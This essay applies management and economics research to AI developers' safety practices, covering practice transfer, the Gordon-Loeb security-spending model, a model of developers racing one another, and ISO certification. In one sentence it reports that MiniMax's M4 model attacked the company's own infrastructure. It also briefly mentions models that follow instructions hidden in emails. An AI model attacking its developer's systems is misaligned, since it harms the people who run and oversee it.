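Copying a practice isn't easy even between units of the same company. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied 122 attempts to transfer 38 successful practices, such as procedures for developing software, between units within eight companies, including AT&T Paradyne, Chevron and Rank Xerox. For each attempt, Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit trying to adopt it, and a third party. The companies returned 271 questionnaires in total.

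The questionnaires measured nine possible barriers and five kinds of difficulty, including delays, overspending and problems at each stage. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted sum of the barriers and the weighted sum of the difficulties that correlate most strongly with each other. The two sums had a correlation of 0.87. The table shows each barrier's weight.

| Barrier | Weight |
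|---|---|
| The receiving unit lacks the background knowledge to use the practice | 0.54 |
| Nobody fully understands why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| The receiving unit lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organisation gives transfers little support | 0.10 |
| The practice has no proven record | 0.09 |
| The receiving unit does not see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
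| The source unit lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The receiving unit is poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

The three largest weights all concern knowledge or the relationship between the units sharing it. The largest barrier was a lack of *absorptive capacity*, the existing knowledge that lets people recognise the value of something new and use it. Managers and business scholars had mostly blamed motives, such as jealousy between divisions or a dislike of ideas from elsewhere. The odd negative weight at the bottom may reflect timing. Szulanski asked about transfers only four to eight months after the new practice came into use, when a unit with strong routines might still have been struggling to abandon its old ones.

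The study probably understates the role of motivation, however. Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to share good practices and were already trying to. When nearly everyone in a sample is motivated, differences in motivation can't explain much. Abandoned transfers were also hard to find, and some of those may have failed for lack of motivation. The same people reported both the barriers and the difficulties, so someone annoyed by a bad transfer may have rated both harshly. Because many questionnaires were incomplete, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271. When Szulanski repeated it with 142, the top three barriers remained the same, but the smaller weights changed.

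Even if these objections hold, firms can fail to copy a practice when they want to and its inventors are willing to help. Rivals in the AI industry have a harder task because they can't normally question each other's staff for weeks or watch each other's release meetings.

Many firms also have to change a practice before they can use it. For example, a developer that releases its model's weights can't rely on the kind of filters a rival runs on its own servers. Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, examined 122 transfers within companies and found that in transfers between countries, the more a unit adapted a practice, the harder the transfer became. One plausible reason is that a unit that changes a practice before understanding it may remove the part that made it work. Open-weight developers often have to adapt safeguards, so they need to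 understand a safeguard's purpose better than a firm that can copy it whole.

### Practices that depend on trust

Gibbons and Henderson note that by 2012 people had written more than 300 books and thousands of articles about Toyota's production system, yet many companies had had great difficulty imitating it. For example, Toyota's workers pull a cord to stop the production line when they see a fault. Any factory can install the cord, but workers will pull it only if they are confident that their managers want to hear about faults and won't punish them for the lost output. General Motors tried to adopt Toyota's methods in the 1980s and 1990s, but its workers had learned to distrust management and expected to lose their jobs if productivity rose.

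Gibbons and Henderson call understandings of this kind *relational contracts*. Each side knows roughly what it should do and what it will get in return, but the terms depend so much on circumstances that no court could enforce them. Drug companies that encouraged their scientists to do publishable research relied on one. Scientists were supposed to work almost like academics while watching for useful drugs, and managers were supposed to reward good science even when no drug resulted. If a project failed, a manager couldn't easily tell whether the scientist had been unlucky or idle. If managers then rewarded only scientists who had found drugs, the others would learn to ignore the official policy.

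A safety team that can delay an AI model's release needs a similar understanding. Its members have to believe that raising a concern the week before a launch won't damage their careers, even if they turn out to be wrong. Executives have to believe that the team won't object to everything. No framework can list every test result that would justify a delay, because much of the evidence will be ambiguous. A rival could quickly copy the rule that set up DeepSeek's release committee, but whether a committee member would vote against a launch the chief executive wanted depends on how the company has treated people who opposed launches before.

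Gibbons and Henderson add that such promises can fail because one side doesn't believe the other (a problem of credibility) or doesn't understand what the other has promised (a problem of clarity). They call their ideas about clarity speculative, but the problem could arise at an AI company. If executives promise to delay a launch for "serious" concerns and then go ahead despite a concern the safety team considers serious, the team may conclude that the promise was insincere, even if the two sides simply meant different things by "serious".

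### What a published framework lets a rival copy

A published framework is useful to a rival, but more so for some practices than for others.

| Practice | What the document can supply | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A definition of the dangerous ability | Tests that show whether a model has it |
| Testing for biological risk | The type of test and how often to run it | Skill in drawing out a model's full ability, and biologists to judge the answers |
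| Security against theft | A list of controls, such as encryption standards | Security staff who keep the controls working and notice intruders |
| Review before release | The committee and its formal powers | Executives who accept delays, and staff who dare to ask for them |

Absorptive capacity is specific to a field. Companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral employ very good machine-learning engineers, who could easily understand a technical paper on training a model to refuse dangerous requests. But they may be unable to tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct. Anthropic had biologists and chemists to question its model, but a smaller company may not know whom to ask.

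DeepSeek's policy shows that a lagging firm can learn more about a practice than its basic outline. Its rule on testing without service-level safeguards addresses a problem specific to open weights, so someone at DeepSeek evidently thought about the purpose of the test. The written policy is good evidence of understanding, but outsiders will need to see test results for a few models before they can judge whether the company also has the skill to test well.

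### Staff who change jobs and tools that anyone can use

AI may be an exception to much of this research, because its people and ideas move between firms unusually freely. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Developers publish a good deal of safety research, and some share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum. They can also use tools that others have built. The British government's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, software for testing models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI to probe other models for bad behaviour.

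Research on other industries supports the idea that people carry practices with them. Scur and colleagues describe a study of American counties where a multinational company opened a plant. Management at existing local plants improved relative to plants in the runner-up counties for the investment, apparently because managers moved between the newcomer and local firms. Gibbons and Henderson likewise conclude that a firm learns a practice much more easily if it can hire someone who has used it. A lagging AI developer could therefore benefit more from one good hire from a leading developer than from the leader's whole framework.

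But the free movement of staff has not been enough to spread safety practices so far. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023, and xAI's founding team in the same year included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both companies quickly learned to build capable models, but three years later both got an F from the Future of Life Institute's panel. The founders left their old employers before safety frameworks had become common, so they could hardly have brought one along, but both companies could have hired people with that experience since.

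A company can also lose a practice when an employee leaves. Managers' departures were one of the main reasons the Indian plants gave up what the consultants had taught them. An AI company whose testing depends on a few experienced people may lose the ability to do it well when they leave, even though its published framework stays the same. An employee who moves brings skill to the new company, but not the trust that took years to build at the old one.

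With a free tool such as Inspect, a developer doesn't need to write its own testing software, but it still has to choose the questions, interpret the answers and decide what to do about a bad result. Inspect had been available for about two years when the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had mentioned no biological or chemical tests for their flagship models, so a lack of software was evidently not what stopped them.

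Lack of knowledge is also a poor explanation for the simplest omissions, such as having no risk officer or releasing a model without a model card.

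## Why firms that know a better practice still do not adopt it

A developer that releases a model without a model card has almost certainly seen its rivals' cards, and it could write its own in a few days. When a company skips a practice this easy, it probably expects to gain little, or the people who would do the work expect to be worse off for it.

### Benefits that nobody sees

The benefit of a *preventive practice* is that something bad does not happen, which is hard to see. Everett Rogers, who did most to establish the study of diffusion, thought that such practices generally spread slowly. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), he explained that people usually have to act now to avoid an unwanted condition later, and that the delayed reward slows adoption. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010), a book chapter, makes a similar point about low-salt diets, burglar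 alarms and flood insurance.

A firm may also never find out whether the practice worked. Suppose a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster, and a safeguard would cut that to 0.5% (both figures are invented). After ten years, a developer without the safeguard has a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for a developer that has it. An executive comparing the two would most likely see that both had clean records and that one had spent more on safety.

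In the meantime, developers can count the requests their filters blocked and the accounts they closed for attempted misuse. These counts are evidence that people attempt misuse, but they don't show how many of those people could have done serious harm.

People aren't always less willing to adopt an innovation because its benefits are preventive. In *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023) surveyed visitors to a Finnish electricity company's website about renting a solar panel or buying solar electricity. Among 284 respondents, the preventive side of solar power, such as limiting climate change, was the strongest predictor of an intention to sign up, although the researchers had expected it to reduce interest. But the respondents chose to answer a power company's survey, and they reported intentions rather than purchases. A solar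 contract also cost only a few euros a month in fixed fees, whereas an AI developer may have to delay its most important product to adopt a safety practice.

### Why competition spreads good management but not always safety

The benefits of good management can also be slow and uncertain, but competition seems to help it spread. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) used World Management Survey data on more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries and found better management where competition was stronger. This was partly because better-run firms had a larger share of the business and partly because the average firm was better run.

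An industry's average management quality can rise without any firm improving, because sales can shift to better-run firms. If two firms score 4 and 2 for management and have equal sales, the average weighted by sales is 3. If the better firm grows to 80% of sales, the average rises to 3.6. Bloom and colleagues found that well-managed firms were more profitable and more likely to survive.

Competition can correct bad management because bad management costs the firm itself money. A factory that loses track of its stock has higher costs, and customers who get late deliveries go elsewhere. But a developer that skips a test for biological risk saves money and can launch earlier. If its model later helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the company. Its customers also can't easily tell whether it tested the model well, so they can't reward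 a rival that did.

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models a similar problem in computer security. Clients can't see how much a firm spends to protect them from attacks. Firms may try to signal their spending to attract clients, but in the model they still spend too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum standard or shifting the losses from clients to firms.

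Even if most customers moved to careful AI developers, the public might not be much safer, because people who want to cause harm could still use the least careful one. Precautions against misuse differ in this way from good management, which improves most of an industry's products when most of its firms adopt it.

### How much a firm spends when others bear the harm

The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a simple model of security spending in 2002, which Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate and extend. In its simplest form, a firm has a probability $v$ of suffering a breach if it spends nothing more on security, and a breach would cost it $L$. If it spends $z$, the probability falls to $S(z)$. The firm chooses $z$ to maximise

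$$[v - S(z)]L - z$$

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the firm stops when another dollar would save it exactly one dollar in expected losses.

Take $S(z) = v/(1 + z)$, with money in millions of dollars. The firm's best choice then satisfies

$$\frac{vL}{(1+z)^2} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad z = \sqrt{vL} - 1$$

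If $v = 0.6$ and $L = 10$, the firm spends $\sqrt{6} - 1$, or about $1.45 million, which leaves a 24% risk of a breach. Suppose the breach would also cost other people $90 million, for a total of $100 million. The best amount to spend for everyone combined is then $\sqrt{60} - 1$, or about $6.75 million, which leaves a risk of under 8%.

| In millions of dollars | Firm spends 1.45 | Firm spends 6.75 |
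|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk of a breach | 24% | 7.7% |
| Expected loss to the firm | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Expected loss to others | 22.0 | 7.0 |
| Firm's expected loss plus spending | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Total cost to everyone | 25.9 | 14.5 |

The higher level of security would cost the firm an extra $5.3 million and save it only $1.7 million in expected losses. The firm therefore declines to adopt it, although other people would be about $15 million better off if it did. Its managers already know exactly what the better security would achieve, so more information would not change their decision.

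Making the firm pay for the whole $100 million would change its decision, provided it had that much. A start-up worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so it would choose as if $L$ were 20 and leave a 17% risk. A firm whose own loss was below about $1.7 million would spend nothing.

Even a firm that bore all the harm would accept some risk, because security costs money. Callegaro and colleagues note that, for the two families of breach-probability functions $S$ that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain-language guide to the model, adds that this limit can fail under other assumptions, and that a firm may do better to spend more on moderately vulnerable data than on its most vulnerable data if spending on the latter achieves little. A developer's low safety budget may therefore reflect indifference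 or the lack of any known safeguard worth buying.

The model also treats attacks as a fixed threat, though real attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the spending recommended by the original model is often too low. People who try to misuse AI models also adapt, so the numbers in the table are best read as illustrating the gap between private and public interest. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned that private firms might rationally underinvest in cybersecurity because attacks on them also harm others.

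On this reasoning, AI developers should be most willing to adopt practices that protect themselves. A developer loses one of its most valuable assets if someone steals a model's weights, whereas nearly all the harm falls on other people if a stranger uses the model to make a pathogen. This difference, along with the ready-made security methods that companies can borrow, may be why the peer ceiling in SaferAI's study was much higher for security against theft than for safeguards against misuse. Self-interest may also explain why MiniMax strengthened its defences after its M4 model attacked the company's own infrastructure.

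### The football makers of Sialkot

A practice can also be good for a company but bad for the employees who have to carry it out. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in Sialkot, Pakistan, where factories make about 30 million footballs a year. Workers there use a metal die to cut hexagons and pentagons from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers had invented a die that fitted more pentagons onto each sheet. By their conservative estimate, it cut total costs by about 1%, a useful saving in an industry with average profit margins of 8%.

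In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected it to catch on quickly. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. Yet one of the largest firms in the city, which hadn't received a free die, had bought 40.

When asked why they hadn't adopted the die, the other firms most often cited resistance from employees. More than 90% of firms paid purely by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it, so their pay would fall while the owner kept the savings. Some cutters misled their employers about how well the die worked. The firm that bought 40 dies paid its workers a monthly salary and a bonus.

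In September 2013, the researchers tested this explanation on the 31 original firms still in business. They randomly chose about half of these firms and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120 at each, roughly a month's pay, for showing the owner that they could use the die. They reminded the other firms of the die's benefits and offered them another demonstration. Among firms that had not yet adopted the die, 5 of the 13 in the bonus group adopted it within six months, compared with none of the 13 in the other group. The two bonuses together cost less than the $413 a month that a typical firm could save.

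The experiment was small, with 26 firms, but if the bonus had no effect, all five adopters would have been in the bonus group by chance only about 2% of the time. A more serious doubt is that owners in the bonus group also heard an explanation of the conflict over pay, which may have persuaded some of them. Atkin and colleagues argue that drawing the owners' attention to the die can't account for the result by itself. According to a summary by J-PAL, a poverty research centre, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* also found that workers' and managers' ability, firm size and product quality didn't explain the low adoption.

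The owners could have changed how they paid their workers. Perhaps they didn't think of it, or perhaps a 1% saving wasn't worth the trouble. Competition didn't force them to change, even though they sold nearly all their footballs in export markets that Atkin and colleagues describe as quite competitive.

### Launch dates and safety work

Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, says in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that such conflicts between workers and owners are common, and that workers may need a share of a technology's benefits before they will report on it truthfully. An AI company could have the same problem if it rewards a product team for launching on time and safety tests delay the launch. The team might tell executives that another round of testing would take two months and find nothing, and the executives might be unable to check.

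There is little direct evidence of such a conflict. AI companies rarely publish how they set bonuses and promotions, and many of the public accounts come from people who left unhappy. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. Both accounts suggest a conflict between launch dates and safety work, but neither shows that pay contributed to it.

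The comparison with Sialkot also has limits. The football firms' owners stood to gain from the new die, but their workers resisted it. At an AI company, executives may want an early launch more than anyone, while some staff argue for caution. Many employees also own shares, so they gain from a successful launch whichever team they work in.

A bonus for safety work would also be harder to design. An owner can see whether a cutter uses a die, but paying a team for each completed safety test would reward quick tests, and paying for good results would reward tests that find nothing. A company could instead refuse to count a launch towards anyone's targets until a separate team had accepted the test results. The product team would then gain nothing by skipping a test, though it would still have a reason to pressure the testers.

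### A model of the race between developers

A company that solved these internal conflicts would still face pressure from its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models that pressure. It follows three AI developers from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. The model fixes the safety share at 5%, and each developer chooses a constant share for capability research.

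Danger rises with a model's capability and with sudden jumps in capability. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. In Gan's main scenario, developers that go more slowly face less risk overall because they know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability. A catastrophe caused by any one of the three developers wipes out the future profits of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and reaching the goal early improves its chances. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

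Let $V$ be the fall in the total danger if all $N$ developers take one month longer. If only one of them does so, the danger falls by $V/N$. The developer that waits gets its profits a month later, which costs it $r$, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize. It accepts the delay only if

$$\frac{V}{N} \geq r + \frac{\kappa \pi (N-1)}{N}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Gan sets $N = 3$, $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$. The right-hand side is then 2.75%, so $V$ has to reach about 8.3% before any developer will wait on its own. If all three wait together, nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the delay is worthwhile once $V$ reaches 0.25%.

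The racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would put 0.06% into it, take 69 months and have about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan then imposes a higher safety share on every developer, as if a demanding safety practice had spread to the whole industry.

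| Computing power for safety | Capability research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share to 25% cuts the racing risk by 21 percentage points, but it also makes speed less dangerous, so the developers speed up. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would have been about 46% if they had kept capability research at 50%, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. Most of the remaining risk comes from the pace they were already keeping. Gan draws the same lesson for the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and outside audits but no limit on speed.

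A single exemplary firm can do little to slow the pace in this model. If one developer slows to the coordinated level, its rivals reduce capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Real developers have shown that they worry about this problem, and some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals operate without them.

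In the model, if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Actual open releases fall well short of this because they come late and developers keep much of their research private.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The 75% risk is an input to the model. Gan took it, along with the 18-month timetable, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose $\kappa$ so that racing developers would put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The model therefore can't show that the real risk is 75%, or that a commercial prize drives real developers.

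The results depend heavily on these choices. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If a lead matters half as much for winning the prize, racing developers put only 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 49%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, developers would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though they don't assume a full-speed race. The exact figures of 53.6% and 4.1% deserve little weight. The conclusion that developers race faster than they would under a common rule is better supported, because it holds in every variation for which Gan reports both outcomes.

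The model also simplifies by leaving customer income out of the developers' payoffs, which directly affects the 25% result. With a quarter of their computing power reserved for safety, the developers therefore put all the rest into capability research and serve no customers. Real companies need revenue, so they probably wouldn't speed up as much.

Gan's model also doesn't explain why a developer would neglect safety research. Developers that could choose their own safety share would move computing power from customers to safety, as Gan points out, because in the model customers are worth nothing to them and a catastrophe would ruin them. The Gordon-Loeb model better explains low spending on safety, while Gan's shows how a race can limit the benefit of safety spending even when every developer spends more.

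### Rewards for careful developers

Safety can also benefit a developer commercially by helping it avoid lawsuits and scandals, hire more easily and attract business customers. Lawsuits, which raise $L$ in Gordon and Loeb's terms, do seem to change what AI companies do. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, after several families had sued it.

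Bad publicity can have a similar effect. In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in its Grok chatbot after people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, causing a public outcry and leading some governments to act against it. But in all three cases, outsiders could see the harm and connect it to a particular product, whereas the victims of a pandemic might never learn whether a model had helped cause it, or which one.

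Anthropic appears to have done well at hiring and winning business customers, but it is unclear how much its reputation for safety helped. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, more than any rival. Anthropic's rapid growth and popular programming tools may also have attracted engineers and customers. Its success at least shows that a company can have the highest safety grades in the industry and still compete.

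Business customers mostly reward the kinds of safety that protect them. A bank will ask whether a model could leak its data or follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email. The bank gains almost nothing directly if the model refuses to help a stranger grow a virus. Some precautions protect both customers and the public, since the controls that protect customers' data can also make a model's weights harder to steal. Demand from these customers may help explain Amazon's high security score.

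A large customer can also demand proof before it buys, as insurers and online platforms sometimes do. Few customers could judge a test for biological risk themselves, so many would ask for a certificate from someone who had inspected the developer.

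## What ISO certificates spread and what they leave unchanged

Customers who can't inspect a supplier often ask for a certificate from someone who has. Many of these certificates are for standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through which national standards institutes agree on common rules. In 2024 there were more than 1.4 million valid certificates for its quality standard alone. Few management practices have spread so far, and researchers have spent decades studying whether certified firms work differently.

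### Standards for management, without required results

ISO 9001, the best-known standard, covers quality. ISO 14001 covers environmental harm, and ISO/IEC 27001, which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers information security. All three require much the same routine. A firm sets a policy and targets, puts people in charge, writes down its procedures, audits itself, has senior managers review the findings, and corrects what went wrong.

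None of these standards requires a particular level of performance. A furniture maker can hold an ISO 9001 certificate while selling flimsy chairs, provided the chairs match their specification and the firm deals properly with complaints. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits. A firm identifies its main effects on the environment, commits to obeying the law and chooses its own targets, so a clean plant and a dirty one can both qualify. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a firm lists the threats to its information, decides which risks to accept and chooses safeguards against the rest. It can omit any of the 93 safeguards in the standard's annex if it justifies the omission.

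This design helped the standards spread, because the same text can suit a foundry, a hospital and a software company. It also makes certificates easy to misread. Certification under the ISO 14000 family of standards requires only that a company have a system for managing its harm to the environment, but *A Review of the Impact of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certifications* repeats a statement from ISO that a certified company minimises that harm.

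To get an ISO certificate, a firm hires a private certifier. ISO doesn't inspect firms itself, and its annual survey explains that it doesn't issue certificates either (ISO, 2017). The certifier's auditors read the firm's procedures, visit its sites, interview staff and check a sample of records against those procedures. If they find a serious gap, the firm must close it before it gets the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between, and may cover the whole company or a single factory or product.

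The firm also chooses and pays its certifier, and can switch to another. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that many kinds of audit work this way, including those for ISO 14001, so auditors have a reason to please the firms they judge.

### What the certificate counts show

GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) summarises the latest survey. The table compares its figures with earlier ones.

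| Valid certificates | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 1,106,356 | 1,265,216 | 837,978 | 1,474,118 |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 346,189 | 528,903 | 300,410 | 676,232 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | 33,290 | 71,549 | 47,291 | 96,709 |

From 2022 to 2024, the number of ISO certificates grew by 17% for quality (ISO 9001), 28% for the environment and 35% for information security, though reporting problems may have distorted these figures. The counts rose much more from 2023 to 2024, by 76% for ISO 9001 and by more than 100% for the other two standards, but most of that rise is probably not real growth, because the 2023 counts were far below ISO's counts for 2022. ISO's *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015) had already warned that the counts fluctuate because some certifiers report inconsistently or skip a year.

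Certificate counts are also a poor guide to how well firms are run. China had 651,851 ISO 9001 certificates in 2024, nearly 23 times as many as the United States, which had 28,783. China has more factories, but it doesn't produce 23 times as many goods, and American manufacturers have the highest average score in the World Management Survey. American firms evidently either learned to manage quality without certificates or had fewer customers who asked for them.

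### Customers who insist on a certificate

By December 2003, firms had certified more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries to ISO 9000. European firms were the first to seek certificates in large numbers. On one common account, they then required their suppliers to get certificates, including those abroad. Once a country's exporters had them, other local firms followed, even those that sold nothing to Europe. Corbett (2008), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, tested this account with data on more than 5,000 firms in nine countries and found the evidence consistent with it.

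*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002), by Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson, uses national figures for 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. Firms obtained more certificates in countries where the state played a larger part in the economy, and in countries where foreign multinationals had a larger presence. Governments and multinationals are big buyers that can insist on a certificate. Firms also obtained more when their country's main trading partners already had many, which is consistent with customers demanding them. They obtained more when countries in a similar trading position had many, which suggests that competitors copied one another for fear of losing orders. National figures can't show why any particular firm applied, but they agree with Corbett's evidence from individual firms.

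The two families of standards seem to have spread differently. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000* compares several kinds of link between countries and finds that ISO 9000 spread mainly between neighbours and trading partners, whereas ISO 14000 spread mainly between neighbours and countries with similar cultures. One plausible reason is that a supplier's faulty parts directly harm a foreign buyer, but its local air pollution does not.

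A customer that won't buy from uncertified suppliers is a *gatekeeper*, a body that can refuse a firm something it needs unless the firm adopts a practice. ISO 9001 requires a firm to check its suppliers, and asking them for certificates is an easy way to do so, so each newly certified firm may become a gatekeeper too. In the Bass model, adoption would then speed up as if firms were imitating one another (a high $q$), although each supplier was only doing what its customer required.

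A gatekeeper can also spread a standard without persuading firms that it works. The Indian weavers who told consultants that a new practice would never work in their factory could refuse it without immediate consequences. A supplier that might lose its largest customer without a certificate will get one whether or not it expects the standard to improve its work.

### Why firms adopt practices they don't use

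The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the likely result in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), ten years before ISO published its first quality standard. Outsiders often can't judge an organisation's results, so they look for the departments, plans and procedures they think a proper organisation should have. Having these makes it easier for an organisation to win money and support. But the procedures may not suit its work, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by keeping the approved procedures on paper, letting staff work as they think best, and avoiding close inspection that might reveal the difference.

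This is the original argument for decoupling, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Managers may sincerely believe that the official procedure is right and that this week's order is an exception. The argument should apply especially to preventive practices, because outsiders can rarely see whether they have worked.

Late adopters may be especially prone to it. *Customization or Conformity?* (1997), by James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell, studied more than 2,700 American hospitals that had adopted total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of errors and waste. Early adopters tended to fit the methods to their own problems, while later ones tended to copy the version that had become normal elsewhere. Hospitals that copied gained more legitimacy with outsiders but less efficiency.

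The early hospitals may have been better run or keener to improve, which would have helped them whatever version they chose. The finding also seems to conflict with Jensen and Szulanski's evidence that adapting a practice makes it harder to transfer between countries. Both can be right if adaptation helps organisations that understand the practice and hurts those that don't. DeepSeek adopted its risk policy late but fitted its tests to open weights, so the policy doesn't look like the empty copying we would expect from Westphal and colleagues' results.

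Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor's *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006) surveyed firms in China with ISO 9000 certificates about how far they used the standard in their daily work. Firms implemented it more thoroughly when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish a failure. Because the firms reported on themselves, the survey probably missed some that held a certificate without following the standard. The pattern still suggests that firms do roughly what gatekeepers check, so customers who ask only to see a certificate will mostly encourage firms to get certified, not to change their daily work.

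### Evidence that certified firms do improve

Other studies find that certification is associated with real changes. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), by David Levine and Michael Toffel, compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that didn't. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and among surviving firms, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters.

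A firm could get some of these benefits from a certificate it ignored. If large customers buy only from certified suppliers, the certificate brings orders and therefore jobs, even if nothing changes on the factory floor. The slight fall in injury rates that Levine and Toffel found among adopters is harder to explain that way, but total injury costs did not fall. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so these results don't show that it failed at its purpose, but they do mean that better quality management did little to protect workers from harm.

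The evidence on ISO 14001 is more relevant because lower pollution, like AI safety, mostly benefits people outside the firm. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with air-pollution law. In another paper that year, they found that certified facilities also reduced their toxic emissions faster. Both improvements require a facility to do more than obtain a certificate.

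Potoski and Prakash call ISO 14001 a "weak sword" programme because it requires outside audits but doesn't make firms publish the results. They think it works because a good reputation is valuable enough to justify some costly improvements and the audits deter some cheating. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, originally didn't even require outside audits.

Facilities choose whether to join, so the ones that did may already have been planning to clean up. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this by modelling the decision to join, but such corrections depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. All the facilities they studied were in the United States, where regulators could inspect them and impose fines. A certificate may have more effect on firms that already face the threat of inspections and fines.

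These results are consistent with the research on decoupling. If half of certified firms cut their pollution by 10% and the other half change nothing, the average falls by 5%, and a large enough study will detect it. But no one can tell from a single certificate which kind of firm holds it. A stricter audit might distinguish them, if the auditor had a reason to be strict.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

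Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test whether changing auditors' incentives would make them more honest. Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's pollution on three visits and reported to the regulator.

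The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, no audit team could take on more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Yet auditors often charged too little to have taken all the readings. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees.

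The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
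- In the second year, they paid by accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

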